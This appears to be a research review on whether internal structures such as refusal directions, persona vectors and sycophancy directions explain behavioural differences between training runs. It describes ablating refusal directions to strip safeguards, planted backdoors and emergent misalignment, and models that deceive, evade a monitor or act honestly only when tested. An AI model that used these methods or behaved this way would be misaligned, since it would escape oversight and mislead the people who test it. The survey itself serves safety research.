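In an appendix, Chang and colleagues ask whether runs that refuse different prompts also differ internally. They began with twelve models from one data recipe, which has three pretraining runs with four post-training seeds each. For each model, they computed a refusal direction from 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, using Arditi and colleagues' method.

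The original finding replicated in all twelve. Ablating a model's own refusal direction raised its average non-refusal rate on plainly harmful requests from 22–30% to 80–98%. Ablating a random direction, tested in one model from each run, changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

Directions from copies of the same run were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.947, while those from different runs were almost perpendicular, at −0.021. One would expect this if each run has its own arbitrary coordinates, as McCann found in Pythia, so it doesn't mean that the runs refuse in different ways.

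To test whether the directions have the same function across runs, the researchers took the direction from one run and ablated it in a model from another. Ablating the direction without changing it had almost no effect. After they applied a rotation that aligned the two runs' activations, ablating it had on average 90% of the effect of ablating the model's own direction, and it passed a threshold set in advance in 11 of the 12 models. They did not see the "inverted" transfer that McCann reported for unrotated steering vectors.

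The experiment shows that a direction from one run can remove refusal in another after a rotation, but not that the two runs use the same direction. About half of the data used to fit the rotation came from formatting tokens that are the same in every prompt. Without those tokens, the rotated direction no longer aligned well with the model's own in the one run where Chang and colleagues checked this. Closer alignment also did not reliably go with a larger effect.

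So far, these are replication tests and comparisons between structures, which leave open why one run refuses a prompt that another answers.

### Testing the direction against behaviour

The appendix goes on to test whether differences along the direction match differences in refusal. Take two models, A and B, from different runs on the same data. For each prompt $p$, let $h_A(p)$ be the projection of A's activation onto A's own refusal direction, and let $v_A(p)$ be A's non-refusal rate. If the direction matters for the differences between runs, then A should refuse a prompt more often than B when its activation lies further along its direction. The measure of this, which Chang and colleagues call the within-pair link, is

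$$\text{link} = -\,\text{corr}_p\big(h_A(p) - h_B(p),\; v_A(p) - v_B(p)\big),$$

again corrected for noise. A link of 1 would mean that the differences in projection perfectly predict the differences in refusal, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

The link depends heavily on where in the network it is measured. At the location fixed in advance, in layer 11, it was 0.362 in the twelve models. A search of every layer and several token positions then found links of about 0.6 at the last token of the prompt in later layers. As a check, one of these locations, in layer 13, was registered before being tested on models from the other 24 data recipes. Across 72 new pairs the link was 0.575, and in 21 of the 24 recipes it was at least 0.5, the threshold set in advance for saying that the difference between runs "runs through" the direction.

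A correlation of 0.575 corresponds to about a third of the variance in how two runs differ across prompts. The correlation was lower in smaller models, at 0.492 with 300 million parameters and at most about 0.34 with 150 million.

The projection in a late layer might only reflect an answer the model has already computed. To test this, the researchers applied the model's output step directly to the layer-13 activations, which gives an early reading of whether the model is about to refuse. That reading had a link of only 0.349, and controlling for it lowered the refusal direction's link only slightly, to 0.528.

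Comparing structures alone would have been misleading, because the largest internal differences between runs were in parts of the network where the link to refusal was close to zero. In these parts, projections were very similar between copies of one run and very different between runs.

A direction for harmfulness, intended as a comparison, was also unreliable. In 71 of the 75 runs, it mostly reflected the last token of the instruction. This may be because 84% of the harmful instructions used to compute it ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In the other four, it measured something else, which Chang and colleagues could not identify. A structural measure computed the same way can therefore mean different things in different runs.

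### Giving one run the projections of another

Chang and colleagues then supplemented the cross-run comparison by changing the projections directly, the kind of intervention that critics of purely correlational evidence ask for. In the simplest version, they steered one model by the same amount on every prompt. Adding two standard deviations along the refusal direction lowered its average non-refusal rate from 48% to 21%, and subtracting two raised it to 74%.

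The more informative experiment used a different amount for each prompt. They took a model $M$ and a model $O$ from another run on the same data, and adjusted $M$'s activation so that its projection on each prompt matched $O$'s, with both measured in standard deviations from the model's own average. If the projection accounts for the difference between the runs, the edited model $M'$ should refuse the same prompts as $O$. They measured success by

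$$\text{closure} = \frac{r(M', O) - r(M, O)}{r(M, M_2) - r(M, O)},$$

where $r$ is the corrected correlation between two profiles and $M_2$ is a copy of $M$ with another post-training seed. Closure is 0 if the edit achieves nothing and 1 if it makes $M'$ as similar to $O$ as two copies of one run are to each other. In a typical pair, the correlation rose from about 0.82 to 0.90, where 0.98 would have been complete success. Across 12 such transfers, the average closure was 0.492, with individual results from 0.395 to 0.622.

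Assigning $O$'s values to the wrong prompts gave a closure of −1.229, meaning that the models became much less alike. The edit therefore works because it changes the right prompts, and a general disturbance would not have the same effect.

Repeating the transfer at the layer-11 location gave an average closure of only 0.029, although ablating the direction found there from every layer had at least doubled the non-refusal rate in 10 of the 12 models. The two interventions are not fully comparable, because the transfer changed activations at only one layer. Still, finding a direction that refusal depends on does not seem to be enough to identify what makes two runs refuse differently.

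These experiments compare internal structure with behaviour, and the transfer is some of the best evidence that an internal difference between training runs causes a difference in what they do. But the transfer covers only one data recipe, three pretraining runs and a single number per prompt, and it leaves about half of the difference unexplained. The experiments also concern only which prompts a model refuses. They don't show whether a run with a stronger refusal direction refuses more often overall, because a correlation over prompts ignores any constant difference between two models, and the transfer leaves the average projection unchanged by design.

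### Fine-tuning seeds and sampling seeds

Other studies of refusal vary the seed at a different stage of training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models on harmless general-purpose questions and answers, which is known to weaken refusal. They repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests.

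Every fine-tuned model complied with more unsafe requests than the model it started from, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, compliance ranged from 73% to 82% among models with identical data and settings. Part of that range comes from the researchers sampling the answers randomly. Their 150 checkpoints also come from far fewer independent runs, because they saved each run after each of five passes over the data. The models in each group share a pretraining run, so the spread reflects only differences in how fine-tuning erodes an existing refusal mechanism.

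*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four finished models and varied only the sampling settings, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. These seeds control the randomness in how a model writes its answers, not in how it is trained. A higher temperature makes less likely words more common. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28% of prompts received different verdicts across the 20 settings, such as a refusal in one and a partial answer in another. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable.

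When comparing runs, variation from sampling is only measurement noise, and averaging can remove most of it. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 3,212 prompts. Sampling added only 0.15 percentage points to the standard deviation of a model's overall rate, compared with 2.7 points from the pretraining run.

Differences that originate in pretraining can also stay hidden until late in post-training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six branches of one pretraining run that differed only in their last 500 million tokens. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the branches scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusal and other benchmarks. Identical DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32 points in the branch that ended on ordinary web text, but by only 24 points in the one that ended on text about safety. Lu and colleagues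 varied the content of the data, so this is not an effect of chance, but it shows that whether researchers see a difference in refusal can depend on the stage at which they measure it.

### Designing a test of the refusal mechanism

The sample size for a claim about which prompts a model refuses is the number of pretraining runs. Post-trained copies of one run have nearly the same profile and refusal direction, so studying 20 of them would provide little more information than studying one. The twelve models in the appendix by Chang and colleagues amount to three independent cases. Extra post-training seeds are more useful for estimating the overall refusal rate, because averaging over them removes some of the variation unrelated to the pretraining run.

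The runs also need to share the same safety data, because changing that data altered the profiles more than changing the run did. Researchers should use other models to choose the layer and token position, as in the layer-13 test.

Researchers could use the 75 runs to test whether the strength of the refusal direction predicts how often a model refuses. For each run, they would measure the gap between harmful and harmless instructions along its own refusal direction, relative to the spread, and average this over the two post-training seeds. They would then subtract the data recipe's average from each run's gap and refusal rate, and correlate the two sets of differences. This removes the effect of the data, which might influence both measures. If a stronger direction leads to more refusal, runs with a larger gap than others in their recipe should also refuse more often. Chang and colleagues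 have released the post-trained models and the judge's labels, so the test would require no new training.

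## Sycophancy and broad misalignment across fine-tuning runs

Researchers have already correlated internal measures with sycophancy and with misbehaviour in general across dozens of fine-tuned models. But most of these models differ in their training data, not just their seed, so the data may have changed both the internals and the behaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same code as material for a security course, so the intent implied by the examples seems to matter more than the code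 itself.

Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the reported rate of misalignment depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception and sycophancy. But they used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so we can't tell how much of the difference between models would remain if they were retrained with different seeds.

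### How much the rate varies between seeds

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table gives the gap in score between the secure and insecure versions. A larger gap means that the insecure code reduced alignment more.

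| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 | not significant | not significant |

Only two of the 12 models showed emergent misalignment with both seeds, and three showed it with one. The results for those three don't establish that the effect was present in one run and absent in the other, because whether a gap is significant depends partly on how noisy the scores were. Llama's gap of 0.99 missed significance, while Qwen3-30B-Base's gap of 1.00 reached it. Each gap also depends on two fine-tuned models, and either could have caused the difference between seeds.

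The seed also affects when misalignment begins. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A rate measured at the end of training therefore partly reflects how early the behaviour started. Most models had nearly mastered insecure coding before they became misaligned, so stopping early would have avoided the misalignment with little loss in task performance.

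Sometimes the seed determines whether a model learns a hidden behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer as a particular US president whenever a prompt contained that president's numeric code, and left two presidents out of the training data. With some seeds but not others, the model also took on the missing presidents' personas when a prompt contained their codes.

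*Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a more gradual difference. A "teacher" model learned to answer in French whenever the prompt stated a female name, and three "student" models were then trained only on number sequences the teacher generated. All three students learned the rule, but they followed it between 15.0% and 38.8% of the time. Either kind of variation would suit a cross-run test if there were a structural measure to compare it with.

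Other changes to fine-tuning on the same data may matter less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule on one narrow dataset but found no strong examples of runs that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned.

The effects of fine-tuning can depend heavily on the starting model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same training on insecure code made some pretraining checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. The pretraining seed can also have large effects, as with refusal. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) trained 278 small transformers on an artificial geography task and found that the pretraining seed changed accuracy on unfamiliar inputs after fine-tuning by up to a factor of seven.

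### The toxic persona feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, gives the best-known explanation of emergent misalignment in terms of a model's internals. It suggests that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen a malicious character, because such a character makes bad advice more likely, and the model would also show more of that character's other habits.

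Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code and on advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each field had three datasets, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and they trained three models with different random seeds on each dataset. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find which features had become more active in the misaligned models. They steered the original GPT-4o with the 1,000 most promising of these and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The top one, which they call the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

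The change in this feature's activity separated misaligned models from aligned ones without error. This result is limited as a cross-run test because the misaligned models in these experiments were the ones trained on wrong answers, so any feature that responds to wrong answers in the training data would separate the models just as well. Wang and colleagues had also selected the feature partly because its activity rose in misaligned models, so the separation is not an independent prediction.

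Their experiments with mixed data help a little to separate the two explanations. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, but misalignment stayed at 0% until the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning. It also shows that the feature's activity can change with the data while the measured behaviour stays the same. They don't report whether, among models trained on the same mixture, those with a more active feature were more misaligned. They also compared a different feature, for sarcasm in fiction, with absurd answers, but used only one seed per dataset.

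The steering tests are better evidence that the feature has a causal role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed them. In both cases Wang and colleagues limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated this kind of steering in three open models. Features chosen for their meaning produced coherent misaligned answers 2.2 to 4.6% of the time on average, compared with at most 0.2% for random features.

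Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, on identical answers that followed a prompt describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in activations to find a small persona subspace. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero across three seeds, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

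This is close to the ideal experiment in which researchers switch a structure off during training. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may have prevented misalignment simply by keeping the model from learning the bad examples. An all-or-nothing intervention also does not show that ordinary differences in the strength of this subspace explain why one seed produces more misalignment than another.

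### Movement along persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) measured such differences in degree in *Persona Vectors*. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. To find one, they prompt a model to show the trait and to avoid it, then subtract the average activations as for a refusal direction. They then measure how far fine-tuning moves the model along this direction:

$$x = (\bar{h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_{\text{before}}) \cdot v,$$

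where $v$ is the persona vector, scaled to length 1, and each $\bar{h}$ is the model's average activation on a fixed set of prompts.

They did this for malice (which they call "evil"), sycophancy and hallucination in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 24 datasets, covering eight subjects with three versions each, from normal answers to severely flawed ones. Movement along a trait's vector had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed that trait. For comparison, movement along one trait's vector had a correlation of 0.34 to 0.86 with the expression of a different trait.

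In that comparison, movement along the vector for one trait predicts a different trait with a correlation of up to 0.86, so much of the relationship isn't specific to the trait. The most likely explanation is that severely flawed data moves a model a long way in several directions and makes several kinds of bad behaviour more common.

Fine-tuning also seems to cause some of the same shift in activations whatever the data contains. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared the activation shifts of 24 models, most of them trained to have different character traits. All 276 pairs of shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, mainly because of a shared component that made up about half of each shift's length. Even with this component removed, the shifts of models with opposite behaviour didn't point in opposite directions.

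In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the effect of the seed from that of the data. They fine-tuned four open models on seven datasets with three seeds each, for 84 runs in total. In copies saved during training, they measured movement along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy. They then used these seven numbers in a standard statistical model to predict whether more than 6% of a copy's answers would be misaligned. Fitted on four datasets, the model was right for 98.1% of the copies from the other three. A rebuilt "evil" persona vector, used alone, was less selective, flagging 96% of the misaligned copies but also a quarter of the others.

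Two further tests on the four fitting datasets show how much these predictions depend on the fitting data. When that data included two seeds of a dataset, the statistical model predicted the third with a balanced accuracy of 94.7% (the average of its accuracy on misaligned copies and on the rest). When a dataset was left out entirely, balanced accuracy on it fell to 71.7%. Most of these errors came from a few cases. For example, when bad medical advice was left out, the statistical model missed every misaligned copy trained on that advice in two of the four models. Its success on the three held-out datasets may therefore depend a lot on their similarity to the medical one, since two of them also consisted of harmful advice.

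High accuracy on a new seed doesn't show that the directions explain differences between seeds, because a method can do well just by learning what a dataset usually does to a model.

### Comparing seeds trained on the same data

The correction suggested for the 75 refusal runs, subtracting the average for each dataset, would work here too. If $x_{ds}$ is the movement along the direction for dataset $d$ and seed $s$, and $y_{ds}$ is the misalignment rate, the correlation becomes

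$$r_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_{d,s}(x_{ds}-\bar{x}_d)(y_{ds}-\bar{y}_d)}{\sqrt{\sum_{d,s}(x_{ds}-\bar{x}_d)^2\,\sum_{d,s}(y_{ds}-\bar{y}_d)^2}}$$

The table gives invented data for nine runs. Each cell shows the movement, followed by the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 1, 3% | 2, 0% | 3, 3% |
| Insecure code | 5, 11% | 6, 14% | 7, 11% |
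| Bad medical advice | 9, 23% | 10, 20% | 11, 23% |

The correlation between movement and misalignment rate is 0.96 across all nine runs but exactly zero within each dataset, because the seeds with the least and the most movement have the same misalignment rate. Movement alone is enough to tell runs trained on bad medical advice from runs trained on correct advice, but not to tell which of the three medical runs is safest. If the runs also start from different models, the averages have to be calculated separately for each combination of model and dataset.

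No published study seems to have reported this correlation for emergent misalignment or sycophancy. A first attempt could use the 84 runs by Nghiem and colleagues, which cover 28 combinations of model and dataset. Subtracting each combination's average would leave 56 independent differences.

Two features of the experiment would make the result hard to interpret. The seed also determined which 1,000 training examples each run used, so the runs within a combination differ slightly in their data. And each misalignment rate is based on only 72 answers, one per question. If the true rate were 20%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points, which could easily hide the differences between seeds. Sampling many more answers from the same models would fix the second problem without any new training.

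Researchers can also follow one model through training and check whether the internal measure and the behaviour change together. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Earlier work had linked the start of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the fine-tuned weights. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn in the first phase but not in later ones, and found no consistent relationship between these turns and misalignment.

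They also found that answer length was a confounder. The model at first appeared to recover after only 40 safe examples, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of this rapid recovery disappeared.

### Adding and removing sycophancy directions

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied it in one finished model from Google's Gemma 2 family. They gave the model 948 situations involving social pressure, with instructions either to behave neutrally or to be agreeable out of warmth, a desire for approval, or fear of conflict. For each of these three motives, they found the eight main directions in which the model's activations differed from those under the neutral instructions.

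Adding these directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing them from a sycophantic run had an effect of less than 7%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the directions can produce sycophancy but that the model doesn't depend on them, because it represents the same information in several places.

The two results are less directly comparable than they look. The removal score is

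$$\frac{KL_{\text{removed}} - KL_{\text{random}}}{KL_{\text{whole layer}} - KL_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $KL$ is the KL divergence in next-word predictions after removing the sycophancy directions, random directions or a whole layer's activations. Wiping out a whole layer damages almost everything a model does. A direction could therefore be important for sycophancy and still have a low score. Jain and colleagues also removed the directions at one layer and only at the last token, leaving later layers free to read the instruction to be agreeable from the rest of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, removed the refusal direction throughout the model.

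If sycophancy has several redundant sources, a cross-run test of any one direction would probably find a weak correlation. A run in which that direction is weak might be just as sycophantic because another source makes up for it.

The behavioural measure needs care too, because sycophancy covers several behaviours. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering along a direction for sycophantic agreement changed how often a model gave in to users' false claims. It barely affected agreement with true claims and didn't affect praise. If a benchmark combined sycophantic agreement and praise in one score, differences in praise between runs could hide a link between this direction and sycophantic agreement.

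### The training stage at which sycophancy arises

Which runs to compare in a sycophancy test depends on which training stage causes the sycophancy. Many papers attribute it to preference training, since people often prefer answers that agree with them. If it does come mainly from preference training, such as DPO, researchers could start from one fine-tuned model and vary only the seed of that last stage.

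*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three open models whose developers released a copy from every training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The table shows the results for OLMo 3, which accounts for three of those four increases.

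| Test | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or validates the user when giving advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The measured effect of supervised fine-tuning on sycophancy depends on the test. OLMo 3 became less likely to abandon a correct answer but much more likely to flatter, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each final model that they could use to raise or lower sycophancy. They used these directions to score the training data, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from supervised fine-tuning. They acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset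 caused the behaviour.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) defends the older view. In its experiments, preference training produced sycophancy even when the data was neutral. Sycophancy increased with the number of examples, and matching the released model's level took at least 75,000. The paper concludes that sycophancy is a feature of the training method. Both findings could be true, because a method can add sycophancy to a model that already has a lot of it from earlier stages.

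There is also some doubt about how sycophantic models are before post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, distinguish how much a model yields to users from which questions it yields on. They tested 741 copies of 30 open models, saved at different points in training. In each test they wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had already given it, then had the user disagree. Because the first verdict was the same for every copy, differences in first answers couldn't affect the comparison. They also measured how often the model changed its verdict after a neutral remark and subtracted this from the rate after disagreement.

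Most of the models already tended to yield to the user before post-training. In OLMo 3, opposition from the user raised the rate of changed verdicts by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage. The effect grew to 59 points within 2,000 steps once the training data included instructions and answers.

Which questions a model yields on is mostly determined after pretraining. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions from earlier copies, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0 means no improvement over knowing how the copy answers without pressure. Copies of the same model saved after preference training scored 0.85 to 0.98. Models with the same pretraining but different post-training scored at most 0.44, and the shared pretrained model scored at most 0.15. Adding activation information improved some predictions by up to 0.26, but the model's own earlier copy still gave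 the best predictions.

This is compatible with the results on refusal, where the pretraining run dominated only among models with the same post-training data. Huang and Cai compared models with different post-training.

Nobody appears to have tested a sycophancy mechanism across many training runs that differ only in their seed. Huang and Cai's 30 models differ in data, size and training method, and Jain and colleagues studied a single model. The post-trained models that Chang and colleagues released could be used for such a test. The first step would be to measure whether they differ in sycophancy by more than sampling error, since they were built to study refusal and may all yield to users about equally often.

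## Deception and hidden behaviours planted in training

Researchers can measure sycophancy by asking a model questions and counting how often it gives in. Deception is harder to measure because a model that misleads its users might also mislead the people who test it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. It argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Comparing deception across training runs would require such labels for every run.

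### Why deception is hard to score

Deception may be too rare to differ between runs. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that current models never deceived strategically in natural settings. By September 2026, Jayabahu had cited, in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a documented case of models learning to deceive in production reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. But people can disagree about whether such behaviour is strategic.

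Smith and colleagues explain the disagreement with the example of a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One could find out by checking whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably following a reflex and not trying to make Alice believe anything.

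A model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications is harder to label. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned the concealment or just picked up a habit of describing some nationalities critically. Smith and colleagues expect the latter, but the summaries alone aren't enough to tell. Labels are also uncertain when a prompt sets up a fictional scenario, because the model may only be playing a role. The same is true when a prompt changes what the model believes, because its false statement may then be sincere.

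A cross-run test could miss a real mechanism if the runs deceive in different ways. Suppose ten runs get past a monitor by planning and ten by habit, and all twenty write misleading summaries about equally often. A structure involved in planning would be strong in the first ten runs and weak in the others, so its strength would not correlate with the rate of misleading summaries, even though it produces the deception in half of the runs.

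A deceptive model may also behave well when measured. If its deception mechanism makes it act honestly whenever it recognises a test, the runs with the strongest mechanism could have the lowest measured rate of deception, and the correlation between the two would have the wrong sign. Reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is a partial remedy. Smith and colleagues consider deception stated there fairly unambiguous, but labels based only on such statements would count all unstated deception as honesty.

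### Path dependence

Deceptive alignment is a form of deception that would arise without anyone planning it. A model would acquire a goal its developers didn't intend, and would behave well during training to protect that goal. Whether this would happen in every run or only in some depends on how much small details of the training process affect the finished model's behaviour, which is called path dependence.

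With high path dependence, what a network learns early tends to stay, and later learning builds on it. Suppose a network could first learn either a feature that makes it easier to learn to accept correction or one that makes it easier to learn deception, and that learning one makes it unlikely to learn the other. The seed could then determine whether a run produces a safe model or a deceptive one. With low path dependence, later training replaces the early structures, so the order of learning doesn't matter and every run produces much the same model.

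Experiments on other behaviours give conflicting evidence about path dependence. Previous-token heads form at around step 1,000 in every Pythia run, which suggests low path dependence. But the BERT classifiers fell into clusters, and those near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, which suggests high path dependence. The degree of path dependence probably varies between training methods and behaviours, so neither result is a good guide to deception.

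If some seeds produce deceptive models and others don't, researchers could in principle test interpretability claims about deception by comparing runs. The runs might fall into distinct clusters, in which case the test would have to compare two groups of models instead of fitting a line. If the relevant structure forms early and persists, researchers could also detect it midway through training and stop the run. However, this variation between seeds would make a safe result in one run weak evidence about the next, even if developers used the same training procedure.

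If the runs are all honest or all deceptive regardless of seed, there is no variation in honesty to correlate with differences inside the models. Examining one run closely would then be more informative than comparing runs, because the findings would probably apply to the others. Even if every run passed an honesty test, the models might not be honest, because they might all be detecting that they are being tested. To get variation, researchers would have to change the data or the rewards as well as the seed, and those changes could be confounders.

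Agreement between runs also doesn't show that each run is stable. A late change in training could make the models from some seeds deceptive but not those from others, so the finished models would differ even though measurements taken midway showed no sign of it.

### One behaviour planted in seven ways

No one has a set of training runs known to vary in strategic deception, so researchers mostly study model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much findings from model organisms depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. They trained 61 models from two open language models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about 1 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were harmless: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in any conversation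 about the military.

They used three kinds of training data:

- documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that take the behaviour for granted
- transcripts of conversations in which a model shows the behaviour
- preference pairs for DPO, in which the better answer shows the behaviour.

Each kind of data was used both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, giving six training methods. The seventh method repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original post-training with altered or added examples, which made up less than 2.5% of the data. This imitates ordinary training data that happens to encourage the behaviour.

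A model may be easier to diagnose simply because it shows a behaviour more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all the versions showed a behaviour about equally often. Nearly all came within six percentage points of the rate for the version with the altered DPO stage. The versions needed very different amounts of training. For the cake facts, the altered DPO stage used 378,301 examples, most of them unrelated to cakes, while training on documents alone needed 960.

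They then applied four interpretability methods, mainly to the differences between each model's activations and those of a version without the behaviour. The first was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The second was steering, in which they added the average difference to a model's activations and looked for the behaviour in the text it generated. The other two were the logit lens, which converts the difference directly into probabilities for the next token, and the Jacobian lens, a variant that corrects for changes in representation between layers. For the first two methods, another language model guessed the behaviour from the output without knowing what it was.

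Interpretability methods gave very different results on models with nearly the same behaviour. The OLMo submarine models mentioned submarines at similar rates, 80.5% after the altered DPO stage and 75.2% after training on transcripts alone, but the logit lens put 3.4% of its probability on relevant words in the first model and 68.7% in the second. No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to interpret, but those from the altered DPO stage were usually among the hardest. Behaviours were harder still to find when they were copied into the other model family by training on a model organism's answers. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in these copies, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models.

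### Three data orders

To check whether chance could explain these differences, Szablewski and colleagues trained the OLMo cake models with three seeds, which changed only the data order. The table shows how often each model stated a false cake fact when asked about baking, and the original run's logit-lens score at its most revealing layer.

| Training method | Behaviour rate with three data orders | Logit-lens score |
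|---|---|---|
| Altered DPO stage | 30.6%, 33.6%, 30.1% | 0.20% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 29.7%, 24.1%, 23.0% | 0.03% |
| Preference pairs, alone | 28.5%, 30.8%, 29.2% | 0.07% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 29.0%, 29.2%, 27.8% | 0.01% |
| Transcripts, alone | 30.6%, 28.3%, 32.2% | 0.04% |
| Documents, mixed | 24.4%, 25.5%, 23.0% | 2.1% |
| Documents, alone | 23.4%, 28.5%, 24.8% | 2.4% |

A method's highest and lowest behaviour rates differed by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Each rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so sampling error alone would produce a gap of about 3.6 points. The average rate ranged from 24.3% to 31.4% across methods, despite the matching.

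The data order had little effect on interpretability either. Szablewski and colleagues report minimal differences between seeds for nearly every method, and where seeds did differ, the range was much narrower than the range between methods. This supports their claim that the training method matters, but it's weaker evidence that seeds don't. As they acknowledge, the cake behaviour was hard to find in most of the models, and scores that are all close to zero can't vary much. The models also share their pretraining, and in the experiments on refusal, the pretraining seed had a large effect on which prompts a model refused, while the post-training seed had very little.

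Szablewski and colleagues deliberately removed most of the variation in behaviour so that they could compare how easily each tool found the same behaviour in different models. Their study therefore tests detection methods, not whether internal structure predicts behaviour. Their results also matter for cross-run tests, because if an internal measure can differ twentyfold between models that behave almost identically, pooling models from different training methods could easily hide a real relationship between that measure and behaviour.

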